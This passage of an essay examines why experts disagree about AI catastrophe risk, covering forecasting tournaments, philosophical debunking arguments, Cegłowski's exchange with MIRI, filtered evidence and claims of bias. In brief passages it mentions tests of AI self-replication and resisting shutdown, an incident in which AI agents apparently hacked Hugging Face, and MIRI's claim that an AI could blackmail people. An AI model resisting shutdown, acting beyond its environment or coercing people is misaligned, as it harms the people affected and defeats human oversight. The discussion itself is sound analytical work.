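Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lack of agreement. The first was that participants weren't able enough, hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. They found moderate evidence against it, because the participants were carefully chosen, worked for many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first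 point the concerned group made for themselves, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

That omission may matter more than it seems, because sceptics often make the same argument in reverse. Shermer, for example, doubts doomsday scenarios because they need many conditions to hold at once. If ten independent conditions are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 35%. Extinction is then about 65% likely if humanity needs all ten to survive, but about 35% likely if extinction needs all ten. Two people could agree on every step and still reach very different estimates because each treats a different outcome as the default.

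### Looking for a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, they could name the events that would bring their views closer together and wait to see whether those events happened. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to look for cruxes, here meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible.

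One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. Theoretical arguments mostly hadn't moved the sceptics, but they would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

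A low figure is less surprising than it sounds. Nobody can expect to be persuaded in a particular direction, because a person who did would already have changed her mind. So a question can be expected to bring two people together only if they predict different answers to it (or if it might make the sceptic the more worried of the two). Here is an invented example of a very good crux:

| | Chance of the discovery | Credence in catastrophe now | If the discovery happens | If it doesn't |
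|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Concerned person | 80% | 25% | 28% | 13% |

The sceptic and the concerned person are 24 points apart today. The discovery would surprise the sceptic and narrow the gap to 22.5 points, while its absence would surprise the concerned person and narrow the gap to 12.5. If both had thought the discovery equally likely, one result might still have narrowed the gap, but the other would have widened it enough to leave the average gap unchanged.

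The groups in the study didn't find a question that divided them like this. Economic growth from AI and progress on many of its abilities turned out to be weak cruxes, even though people often argue about them. The groups were also uncertain about different things, so a result that mattered a great deal to one group would often leave the other's views unchanged. The concerned group would learn most from how alignment research progressed, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that visibly sought power.

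Most of the questions are due to be resolved in 2030. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to the METR question but don't settle it. OpenAI's agents showed by hacking Hugging Face that AI systems can do damage outside their closed environments, but the question requires an evaluator to find that a system can copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. LeCun replied that the agents were carrying out an assigned task, which suggests that people may also argue about what such a finding means.

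### The next thousand years

The third explanation, different expectations about the distant future, had more support. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

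These sceptics thought that AI could do harm and would keep improving, but they doubted that things would go so badly so soon. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Several sceptics still called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

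Some sceptics defended this long delay by arguing that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. These are mostly questions about causes, like those Koçak and colleagues found behind podcast guests' disagreements.

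A difference in worldview, the fourth explanation, was behind them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be just as bad for us. The concerned also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future.

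Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether that last difference was a sign of bias. One said it depends on whether the concerned also trust long arguments on other subjects, because if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue at length, because precedent is against them. That seems to explain why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

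After the participants failed to converge, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how far explicit arguments produce such beliefs at all. They mentioned worldviews that are hard to put into words, and "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences unrelated to evidence, such as the motives Kunda studied. They did not measure any. People with very different priors can also stay far apart after sharing a lot of evidence, so the result is to be expected with or without motivated reasoning. The researchers had also chosen people with strong opposing views, who are presumably harder to persuade than most.

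The best hint of social influence was that both groups would find it highly informative to learn that their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. This could mean that people want to agree with their friends. Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. They also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early readers guessed that the concerned might be more open to new experiences. Each group had 11 people, and the groups differed in profession, so these observations are ideas for another study rather than findings.

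### Scoring the forecasts

Goldman trusted track records most as evidence of expertise, because even a novice can check them. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must have some expertise.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved on four tests:

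| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists assigned the actual result on each test two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four tests were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the specialists' favour. The true ratio is probably much closer to that for a single test, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all four.

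Specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology, which is a reason not to conclude that they simply know more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists also overestimated by more how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

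The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A novice who followed the best short-term forecasters would therefore get no clear guidance about existential risk. This could change as more questions get answers, since accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

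Forecasts made closer to the event have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. But forecasters were 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies overestimated it slightly, so they came fairly close despite their obvious interest in talking up AI.

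These records weaken one popular argument for scepticism. A reader of the 2023 study wrote that an argument's failure to move smart people with a good record of prediction is an extremely strong sign that it is not good enough. It would be a strong sign if they had earned that record by predicting AI, but superforecasters mostly earned it on other subjects, and they have done worse than the specialists on AI. Someone who relied on them to predict the speed of AI progress should now rely on them less.

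However, the dispute is only partly about how fast AI improves, and the records provide much less evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals or whether people could correct them. The passing of time won't test the estimates of catastrophe very well either. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be just under 2%. Seven years without a catastrophe would be about 98% likely on their view and nearly certain on the sceptics', so it would be almost no evidence either way.

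A more useful test may be whether Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. If he does, superforecasters will have been badly wrong about timing again. But the sceptics in the 2023 study already thought that powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, so its early arrival would change their estimate of the risk only if they also concluded that society would have too little time to respond.

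## What a debunking explanation can establish

Neither argument nor time seems likely to settle soon how probable an AI catastrophe is, so it would be convenient if we could settle it by finding out why people believe what they do. Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely, mostly in debates about morality, when the cause of a belief counts against it. Their conditions are much stricter than critics in the AI dispute usually assume.

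### The two premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, divides a debunking argument into a causal premise, that some factor explains the belief, and an epistemic premise, that this factor is "off track", meaning it doesn't lead people towards the truth. Once someone learns that both premises are true of her belief, she is no longer justified in holding it. The plainest case is a belief someone chose by flipping a coin. A motive can also be off track, as in Kahane's example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

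The causal premise requires more than a factor that helped cause the belief. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity. His lack of musical talent is part of the explanation of his belief, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt the theory. Kahane says a debunking argument works only if the off-track factor excludes anything that would have led the person to the truth. If a safety researcher first read about AI risk because her boyfriend belonged to a reading group, his membership explains why she came across the argument, but not why she accepted it.

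People can also find good reasons for a belief that had a bad origin. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx may later have found good reasons for his views and kept them because of those reasons. The debunking explanation would still work if the disease had also shaped his reasoning, so that he would have found supporting reasons whatever the facts were. Similarly, suppose an engineer first called the risk small because he wanted a job at an AI company. If he has since studied the question in a way that could have changed his mind, his wish for the job no longer explains his belief in the way a debunking argument requires.

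The motivated reasoning that psychologists have measured usually influences people's judgement without replacing it. Thaler's participants, for example, trusted welcome political news about nine percentage points more than unwelcome news. If motives affect beliefs about AI to a similar degree, that justifies discounting those beliefs somewhat, but not ignoring them. Kahane complains that some scholars skip assessing the size of the effect. They treat a surprising guess about where a view came from as established, and then treat the view as discredited.

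The epistemic premise fails when the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. "You only think that because you work at an AI company" is harder to assess, because the job brings both a salary that depends on AI and daily experience of how the models behave. As with the toxicologists in industry, a critic would have to separate the influence of the salary from that of the experience before calling the cause off track.

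### Undercutting and rebutting

Suppose a thermometer gives a child's temperature as 39°C. If a second, reliable thermometer then shows 36.8°C, its reading rebuts the first, because it is evidence that the child has no fever. If the parents discover instead that the first thermometer always shows 39°C, the discovery undercuts the first reading. They have lost their evidence of a fever but have no new evidence that the child is well, so they should go back to whatever they thought before they took her temperature.

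A debunking argument can only undercut the reasons for holding a belief; it can't show that the belief is false. Kahane calls such arguments "purely negative" and points out that they may apply to both sides of a dispute at once. Suppose one critic proved that every concerned person believes in the danger of AI out of vanity, and another proved that every sceptic denies it for money. Neither proof would change how dangerous AI is. We could no longer use anyone's opinion as evidence, so we would still have to study AI itself to estimate the risk.

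A sceptic might reply that without the opinions of the concerned, nothing suggests a catastrophe, so its probability must be tiny. That could be right, but it assumes that a catastrophe is very unlikely unless there is special evidence for it. The concerned, who treat disaster as the default, reject this assumption. So the sceptic needs an argument about the risk itself, which debunking can't provide.

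How much a debunking argument damages a belief depends on what else supports the belief. Kahane distinguishes between whether a person's belief is justified and whether it could be, perhaps by reasons she already has. Other people can examine the stated reasons for a belief, whatever caused them, but if the belief rests on intuition alone, there may be nothing else to examine. Some estimates of AI risk seem to rest partly on intuition. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because the world just doesn't end, or at 25% because cleverer species displace others, may not be able to say much more to support the exact figure. If she learned that her figure came from a cheerful or gloomy temperament, she would have little reason to keep it.

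A debunking argument can also target a consensus. Kahane gives an example from ethics, the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant life she liked. Most philosophers think we have good reason to refuse it, and conclude that pleasure isn't all that matters. But Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of those students become philosophers. This selection effect makes the philosophers' agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the argument itself any better or worse. Much the same selection effect weakens the evidence from agreement among AI safety researchers.

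### Whether a cause adds anything to a disagreement

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and he found this disturbing.

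White argued that discoveries like Cohen's are disturbing mainly because they reveal disagreement. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes his test case, in which Harvard has no graduate students but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White granted that this should still worry Cohen, but thought the reason was that intelligent people who had studied the question carefully would have disagreed with him. If White is right, an AI researcher who discovers that her supervisor shaped her view of the risk has learned little that she couldn't have learned by noticing how many able colleagues disagree with her, and tracing everyone's motives would be mostly a waste of time.

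Katia Vavova thinks that disagreement about a belief and a suspicious cause for it are both evidence of error, and that either can exist without the other. For example, if a dictator had brainwashed a whole population into holding some belief, nobody would dispute it, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing ought to doubt the belief.

Her main example is an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a version of the video with hidden cues, and that all of them read the data as the cues suggested. They won't say which group she was in. She can't reasonably argue that, since pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have seen the ordinary video. She has learned that there is a 50% chance that hidden cues distorted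 her judgement, and she can't use that same judgement to rule this out.

Vavova's rule is that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. By this rule, Cohen should become less confident. He had always considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, so the pattern gave him reason to think that at least one of them was misleading its students, and it could have been his. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, and so more likely to sway students by personality, he could have kept his view.

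The rule applies equally to both camps in the AI dispute. An engineer with shares in an AI company can't argue that the risk is small and that her shares therefore can't have misled her, and a campaigner can't argue that the danger is real and that his fear must therefore be helping him see clearly. Either could point out that people without the shares or the fear read the evidence the same way, since that argument doesn't depend on any assumption about how dangerous AI is.

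Vavova also considered a stricter rule, under which people must give up any belief unless they have independent reason to think they are not mistaken. She rejected it because hardly any belief would survive, since nobody can show that her mind works properly without using it. This matters in the AI dispute, where people often point out that an opponent could have a motive. Everyone could have a motive, just as everyone could have seen a video with hidden cues. The woman in the experiment has to revise her belief because she knows that the chance was one in two. Establishing such a chance for a particular AI researcher is a separate difficulty.

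A person who accepts that something has distorted her judgement still needs to know in which direction. A safety researcher should lower her estimate of AI risk if her career has pushed it up, and raise it if fear has pushed it down, as fear did for many participants in the electric-shock experiment. If she can't tell which influence was stronger, she can only treat the figure as less reliable. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, also describes "gray cases", where learning the cause of a belief is worrying but not worrying enough to justify giving the belief up. He argues that learning the cause is then a reason to investigate further. Many suspicions about AI researchers seem to be of this kind.

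### What an expert's word is worth

An invented example shows how far a motive should change our minds. A listener gives some claim about the danger of AI a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert then asserts it, without giving reasons. What the listener should think now depends on the likelihood ratio of her assertion:

| What drives the expert | Chance she says it if true | Chance she says it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new credence |
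|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, with some mistakes | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Motive alone | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Either of these, with even odds | 85% | 55% | about 1.5 | about 28% |
| The truth, against her interest | 40% | 5% | 8 | about 67% |

If motive alone drives the expert, the listener should stay at 20%, because she would have made the same claim whether or not it was true, so her making it is no evidence either way. His credence should fall below 20% only if she is more likely to make the claim when it is false. That may be true of a few people, such as a contrarian who enjoys defending errors, but a salary doesn't have that effect. If the listener had trusted the expert at first and gone up to 50%, learning about her motive should bring him back to 20%.

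In the third row, the listener doesn't know whether the expert is honest or motivated, and gives the two even odds. He can then learn about the expert as well as the claim from what she says. An honest expert would assert the claim only 32% of the time, because it is probably false and she is usually right. A motivated expert would assert it 90% of the time. After hearing the assertion, the listener should therefore think there is about a 74% chance that the expert is motivated. In this way, people who find a claim improbable will become more suspicious of anyone who makes it. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it means that a sceptic and a concerned person can hear the same speech and honestly reach different conclusions about the speaker's motives.

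The last row shows why a statement against interest can be so persuasive. The expert would probably keep quiet even if the claim were true, but she would hardly ever make it if it were false. Her silence would be much weaker evidence, because it is 60% likely if the claim is true and 95% likely if it is false. It should lower the listener's credence only from 20% to about 14%. The same calculation applies to reassurance. If the head of a charity funded by worried donors announced that the claim was false, and the likelihood ratio was 8 in the other direction, the listener's credence would fall from 20% to 3%.

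In practice, the numbers are hard to choose. People will put Coxon's warning in the last row if they think he gave up a lot by resigning from Anthropic, or in the second if they think he wanted publicity.

### Testimony and argument

The listener in that example had only the expert's word to go on. His situation changes if the expert also explains her reasons. Suppose a doctor tells a colleague that a patient's leg is broken. The colleague believes her because she is a good doctor, and would be more doubtful if she earned a fee for every operation. Once he sees the fracture on the X-ray himself, he can learn little more about the leg from her skill or from whether she earns a fee.

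Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for this is that argument screens off authority. He expressed it as an equation between two probabilities:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". So once someone knows the argument, learning that an expert believes the conclusion shouldn't change the probability. The reasoning is that the truth affects an expert's opinion only through the evidence and arguments available to her, so anyone who has those no longer needs the opinion. The same holds for her motives, so a person who has fully understood and checked an argument can ignore what the speaker stood to gain.

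The equation is an idealisation, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can do entirely without authority. An experienced expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Some steps in the argument also depend on judgement that took her decades to acquire. If two doctors look at the same faint line on an X-ray, the one who has seen ten thousand other X-rays is more likely to know whether it is a fracture.

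The equation doesn't apply to someone who can't check the argument, because she knows only that it sounded good, not how good it is. Suppose a skilled speaker can convince her 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. Her conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a credence of 20% should not change. A specialist would find the same speaker convincing 90% of the time when the claim was true, but only 30% of the time when it was false, because she would usually spot the mistake. If he convinces her, her credence should rise from 20% to about 43%. So the specialist can set the speaker's motives aside, but the novice still needs to consider them, along with the other items on Goldman's list.

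### Cegłowski and MIRI

Both ways of judging an argument appear in an exchange about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". The text on his website, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), distinguishes an inside view, which examines an argument on its merits, from an outside view, which looks only at its form and at the people who make it. Cegłowski used both to attack the fear of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied point by point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk to readers in June 2026.

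Cegłowski gave his objections to the argument first, so he was not guilty of what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. These are some of them, with MIRI's replies:

| Cegłowski | MIRI |
|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant AI might be unable to control people | An AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and people are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail |
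| In the 1930s the Australian army failed to wipe out the emus, even with machine guns | Repeated contests favour the more intelligent side, and people went from clubbing rats to poisoning them |
| The smartest person he ever met spent his time smoking and playing computer games, so an AI might have no ambition either | Companies have reason to build AI that pursues its tasks effectively, and a goal to maximise is easier to specify than laziness |
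| Nobody can operate on her own brain to become a better surgeon | A program can install improvements to itself and restart, or copy itself |

Readers can judge these points without knowing anything about who made them. Cegłowski dislikes the politics of Silicon Valley, and MIRI depends on donors who worry about AI, but neither fact affects whether a program could hire someone to catch a cat. MIRI seems to have the stronger argument about cats and surgery. Cegłowski's point about ambition is harder to dismiss, because MIRI itself accepted that developers might be able to build systems with limited goals, and said that someone would have to work out how.

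Events have also affected some of his objections. Cegłowski noted that successful AI came from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left nothing for an AI to adjust to improve itself. By July 2026, over a thousand AI company employees were worried enough about AI automating AI research to sign a letter about it. He also objected that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of programming perfect values into a superintelligence at the first attempt. That is a good argument against trying this, and MIRI agreed that nobody should, but it is not a reason to expect AI to be safe. Yampolskiy makes much the same point about bugs to argue that AI is dangerous.

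The best part of Cegłowski's outside view concerns the person hearing an argument. In his twenties he would drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Later he read an essay by Scott Alexander, who is himself concerned about AI risk. As a young man, Alexander had found one crank's history of the world after another completely convincing. Because the histories contradicted each other, he concluded that his own sense of being convinced was very weak evidence. Cegłowski then imagined visitors in robes who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming. Someone who can't find the flaw in their case should still treat the robes as a reason for doubt.

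This meets Vavova's condition. A person with a record of falling for false arguments has good reason to distrust his own judgement, and that reason doesn't depend on any assumption about AI. But it applies to every argument he finds persuasive, including Cegłowski's. If he discounts both sides equally, he keeps the credence he started with rather than adopting Cegłowski's conclusion.

His other outside-view points were about how belief in superintelligence resembles religion and how it affects people. Boing Boing (2016) quotes his phrases "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse". He thought believers might see themselves as heroes or manipulate people, and that they would neglect everything else. In a passage Boing Boing reprinted, he described poverty in California and observed that, if trillions of future lives are at stake, "it's not rational to work on any other problem". These are reasons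 to worry about what the belief does to people, but a true belief could have the same effects. MIRI remarked that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by how impressed they were with the temperament of Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start the atomic bomb project.

MIRI's general reply was that a good argument should be more likely to succeed against a false claim than against a true one. Someone can sneer at a clown just as easily whether he says that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, but the objection "then 0 would equal 1" works only if he says 5. MIRI also mentioned Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose high-yield wheat is credited with saving vast numbers of people from famine. If he had predicted he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since almost nobody who says such a thing is right.

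The outside view can be accurate as a general policy, even though MIRI is right that it can't pick out the exceptions. If one in a million people who predict saving a billion lives is right, a listener who rejects them all will be wrong once in a million times. How much harm that one mistake would do is a separate question, and it was the reason for Price's rule about improbable disasters. The clown example also assumes an audience that can do arithmetic, but someone who can't has good reason to care how often clowns get their sums wrong. MIRI accepted that surface appearances are useful up to a point and added that they looked fairly good for AI risk, naming Hinton and Stuart Russell among the scientists who took it seriously.

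So MIRI's advice suits readers who can judge the steps of the argument, while Cegłowski's suits readers who can't, or who wrongly think they can. One such step, which MIRI listed among five cruxes, is the claim that an AI could become more powerful without becoming kinder. Most people probably can't judge at least some of the steps.

Cegłowski's most serious outside-view criticism may be that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", interesting to think about but impossible to test. Motives can more easily shape a belief that no experiment can correct. MIRI called the difficulty of testing "a huge problem". Testing has become easier since 2017, because researchers can now observe the behavior of capable models in safety tests, but those tests don't directly show whether a catastrophe will happen.

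### Filtered evidence

The best case for debunking is that the listener may not have seen the whole argument. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* uses the term "filtered evidence" for evidence that somebody selected because it supports or opposes a claim. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagined a "clever arguer" trying to persuade people that a particular box contains a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, so he mentions every true sign that the diamond is in that box and leaves out the rest. With enough signs to choose from, he could make a naive listener believe anything.

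The forum post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives a numerical example of the problem. A coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one, so each head doubles the odds that it favours heads and each tail halves them. A reporter truthfully says that three flips came up heads. If there were only three flips, the odds that the coin favours heads are 8 to 1. But if the reporter watched ten flips and mentions every head but no tails, the other seven were tails and the odds are 1 to 16. A listener who knew this would conclude that the coin probably favours tails.

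Often a listener won't know the rule. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be hearing a complete report of three flips or a selective report of ten. The two possibilities nearly cancel out, so he should put the chance that the coin favours heads at about 51%, almost where he began, even though everything the reporter told him was true.

An AI company that ran ten safety tests and published only the three that its model passed would be reporting in this way. So would a campaign group that collected every case of an AI model deceiving its users and ignored the far greater number of ordinary conversations. In either case, a reader could check each published item, find it accurate and still be badly misled. Drug companies mislead doctors in the same way when they leave disappointing trials unpublished. In such cases, pointing to the reporter's motive is a fair criticism of the argument itself,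 because the motive affects what the argument leaves out.

A known filter can even provide evidence against a claim. The listener who reached 1 to 16 did so because he knew that a reporter looking for heads had found only three in ten flips. Similarly, if a rich organisation had searched for years for dangerous behaviour in AI models and found only trivial signs of it, that would suggest the danger was small. This conclusion would depend on how little the long search had found, not on the organisation's motive alone. In the AI dispute, nobody knows how many observations the reported evidence was selected from.

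One remedy is to listen to a second reporter with the opposite motive. If she mentions only tails, she will supply the seven that the first reporter left out, and a listener who hears both will arrive at odds of 1 to 16 without knowing either reporter's motives. This works only if the reporters are equally diligent. If the second gets bored after reporting one tail, a listener who takes both reports at face value will end up with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of heads. This is a problem for the debate about AI risk, because most people who find the case for concern unconvincing don't stay to argue.

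Checking whether new evidence fits what one already has is a less dependable remedy. The philosophers Trpin and Justin simulated reasoners who became suspicious when new evidence fitted badly with the rest. This made their beliefs more accurate when the evidence contained random errors, but tended to mislead them when the evidence was systematically biased. Likewise, a person who has read only one camp's writing may distrust the first honest report from outside it because it doesn't fit what they have read.

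Looking for facts that people admit but would prefer to be false is more useful. LeCun did not dispute that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, only what it meant. Filtering by alarmed people can't explain why he accepts that it happened, though it could explain why readers hear about it more often than about the tasks that agents complete without trouble. Filtering also affects observations more than reasoning. Anyone with the necessary knowledge can check whether a system's intelligence implies that it will have humane goals, no matter who raised the question, but they can't see objections that nobody has written down.

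## Why claims of bias are hard to justify and easy to turn around

*Disagreement and Public Controversy*, by the philosopher David Christensen (2014), contrasts two disagreements. In the first, a woman at a contest for high-school musicians is sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man beside her says the opposite. When she learns that he is Aksel's father, she hardly needs to change her mind. In the second, two friends who have split restaurant bills in their heads for years get different answers, $43 and $45. When they have disagreed before, checking with a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often. Both should therefore become much less confident, including the one who is right.

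The woman at the contest believes that parents overrate their children, and this belief doesn't depend on what she thought of the two performances, even though she may know less about psychology than the friends know about arithmetic. The friend who got $43 could only argue that anyone who got $45 must have slipped because the answer is $43, which relies on the sum in dispute. Christensen therefore asks for an independent reason to distrust an opponent, much as Vavova asks for one before people doubt their own beliefs.

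An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and competent on a question as oneself. Conciliationists, such as Christensen, think that a person who has strong independent reason to regard her opponents as peers should lower her confidence. Defenders of a steadfast view think she can sometimes stay as confident as she was, even without an independent reason to distrust them. They argue that if she has read the evidence correctly, she shouldn't have to give up the right answer because somebody else made a mistake.

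The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives an example in which it seems reasonable to hold firm when someone disagrees. A man has eaten at the same Thai restaurant for years and is certain it is on Michigan Avenue. A friend who goes just as often insists that it is on State Street. The man knows that he himself isn't drunk, exhausted or joking, but he can't be as sure about his friend, so he may conclude that something is wrong with the friend. Christensen replies that this reasoning rarely helps when large groups disagree. A sceptic about AI risk knows that she is sober and sincere, but to dismiss the other side this way she would have to believe that everyone concerned about the risk is drunk or joking and that none of her fellow sceptics are.

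### Four ways to call an opponent biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes four strategies people use to justify calling an opponent biased. He uses "bias" to mean a tendency to misjudge a question, so a biased person can still be right.

In dogmatic dismissal, a person assumes that her own answer is right and infers that her opponent is wrong. Since he has the evidence and the ability, and hasn't just made a slip, she concludes that he must be biased. A sceptic could reason this way about Hinton, and a concerned researcher about LeCun, without knowing anything about either man's motives. Ballantyne objects that the same argument can be used against anybody, including people who know far more than the person using it. Anyone who relied on it would never have to change her mind.

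A person can also argue that her opponent is biased because he has failed to respond to compelling evidence. She needs to show that the evidence allows only one reasonable view, that her opponent has this evidence and still rejects the view, and that bias is the best explanation. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who calls members of the Flat Earth Society "intellectually perverse" because they have seen the photographs from space. Ballantyne accepts the strategy for cases like this but thinks the evidence is rarely this strong in the disagreements people care about.

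A concerned researcher might say that anyone who knows AI agents have hacked another company, and still puts the risk at 0.1%, must be biased. A sceptic might say the same of anyone who knows how slowly past technologies changed the world and still says 25%. Neither set of facts determines a particular probability. The forecasters and specialists who argued for eight weeks learned each other's evidence and still disagreed. Inferring bias from someone's conclusion works better for narrower claims. Someone who has seen the results and still denies that AI can reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad is ignoring compelling evidence.

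The woman at the music contest uses a third strategy, attributing a biasing factor. She needs reason to believe that fatherhood tends to bias such judgements and that the man is Aksel's father, and she must know of nothing that counteracts the bias. Ballantyne imagines that the father is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. If she knew that, she could no longer assume he was biased.

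Ballantyne has several objections to the way people use this strategy. People have only rough theories about what biases others, and experiments have found that they sometimes expect more bias in others than there is. They also tend to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. If a cyclist crashes, they think he is reckless, though he may have been late for an appointment. And someone who alleges bias may know of nothing that counteracts it only because she has not looked. Ballantyne therefore suggests a further condition, that she has searched properly. The biasing factor must also not apply to her, or the argument will discredit her too.

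Suppose a sceptic says that a safety researcher's salary biases her, and she says that his shares in an AI company bias him. Each would need evidence that such financial interests distort estimates of AI risk, and the surveys of AI researchers don't provide it. Each would also have to look for counteracting factors, since she may have turned down a better-paid job and his job may be to study how models fail. If he never mentions extinction in public, a confidentiality agreement could explain his silence just as well as greed could.

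The last strategy, self-exculpation, requires no information about the opponent's life. Someone using it reasons, "One of us has made a mistake because of bias, and I am not biased, so it must be my opponent." The philosopher Richard Fumerton reasoned roughly like this. He thought he had more self-knowledge than many other academics and could therefore discount their disagreement to some extent, though he admitted that he risked "sounding like a bit of a jerk".

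A sceptic who owns no shares in AI could say the same, and so could a concerned researcher who loves technology and would be delighted to be wrong. Both may be sincere, and it isn't obvious that bias has led either into a mistake, since people with different priors can disagree without being biased. Ballantyne mainly objects that people are bad at telling whether they themselves are biased.

### The bias blind spot

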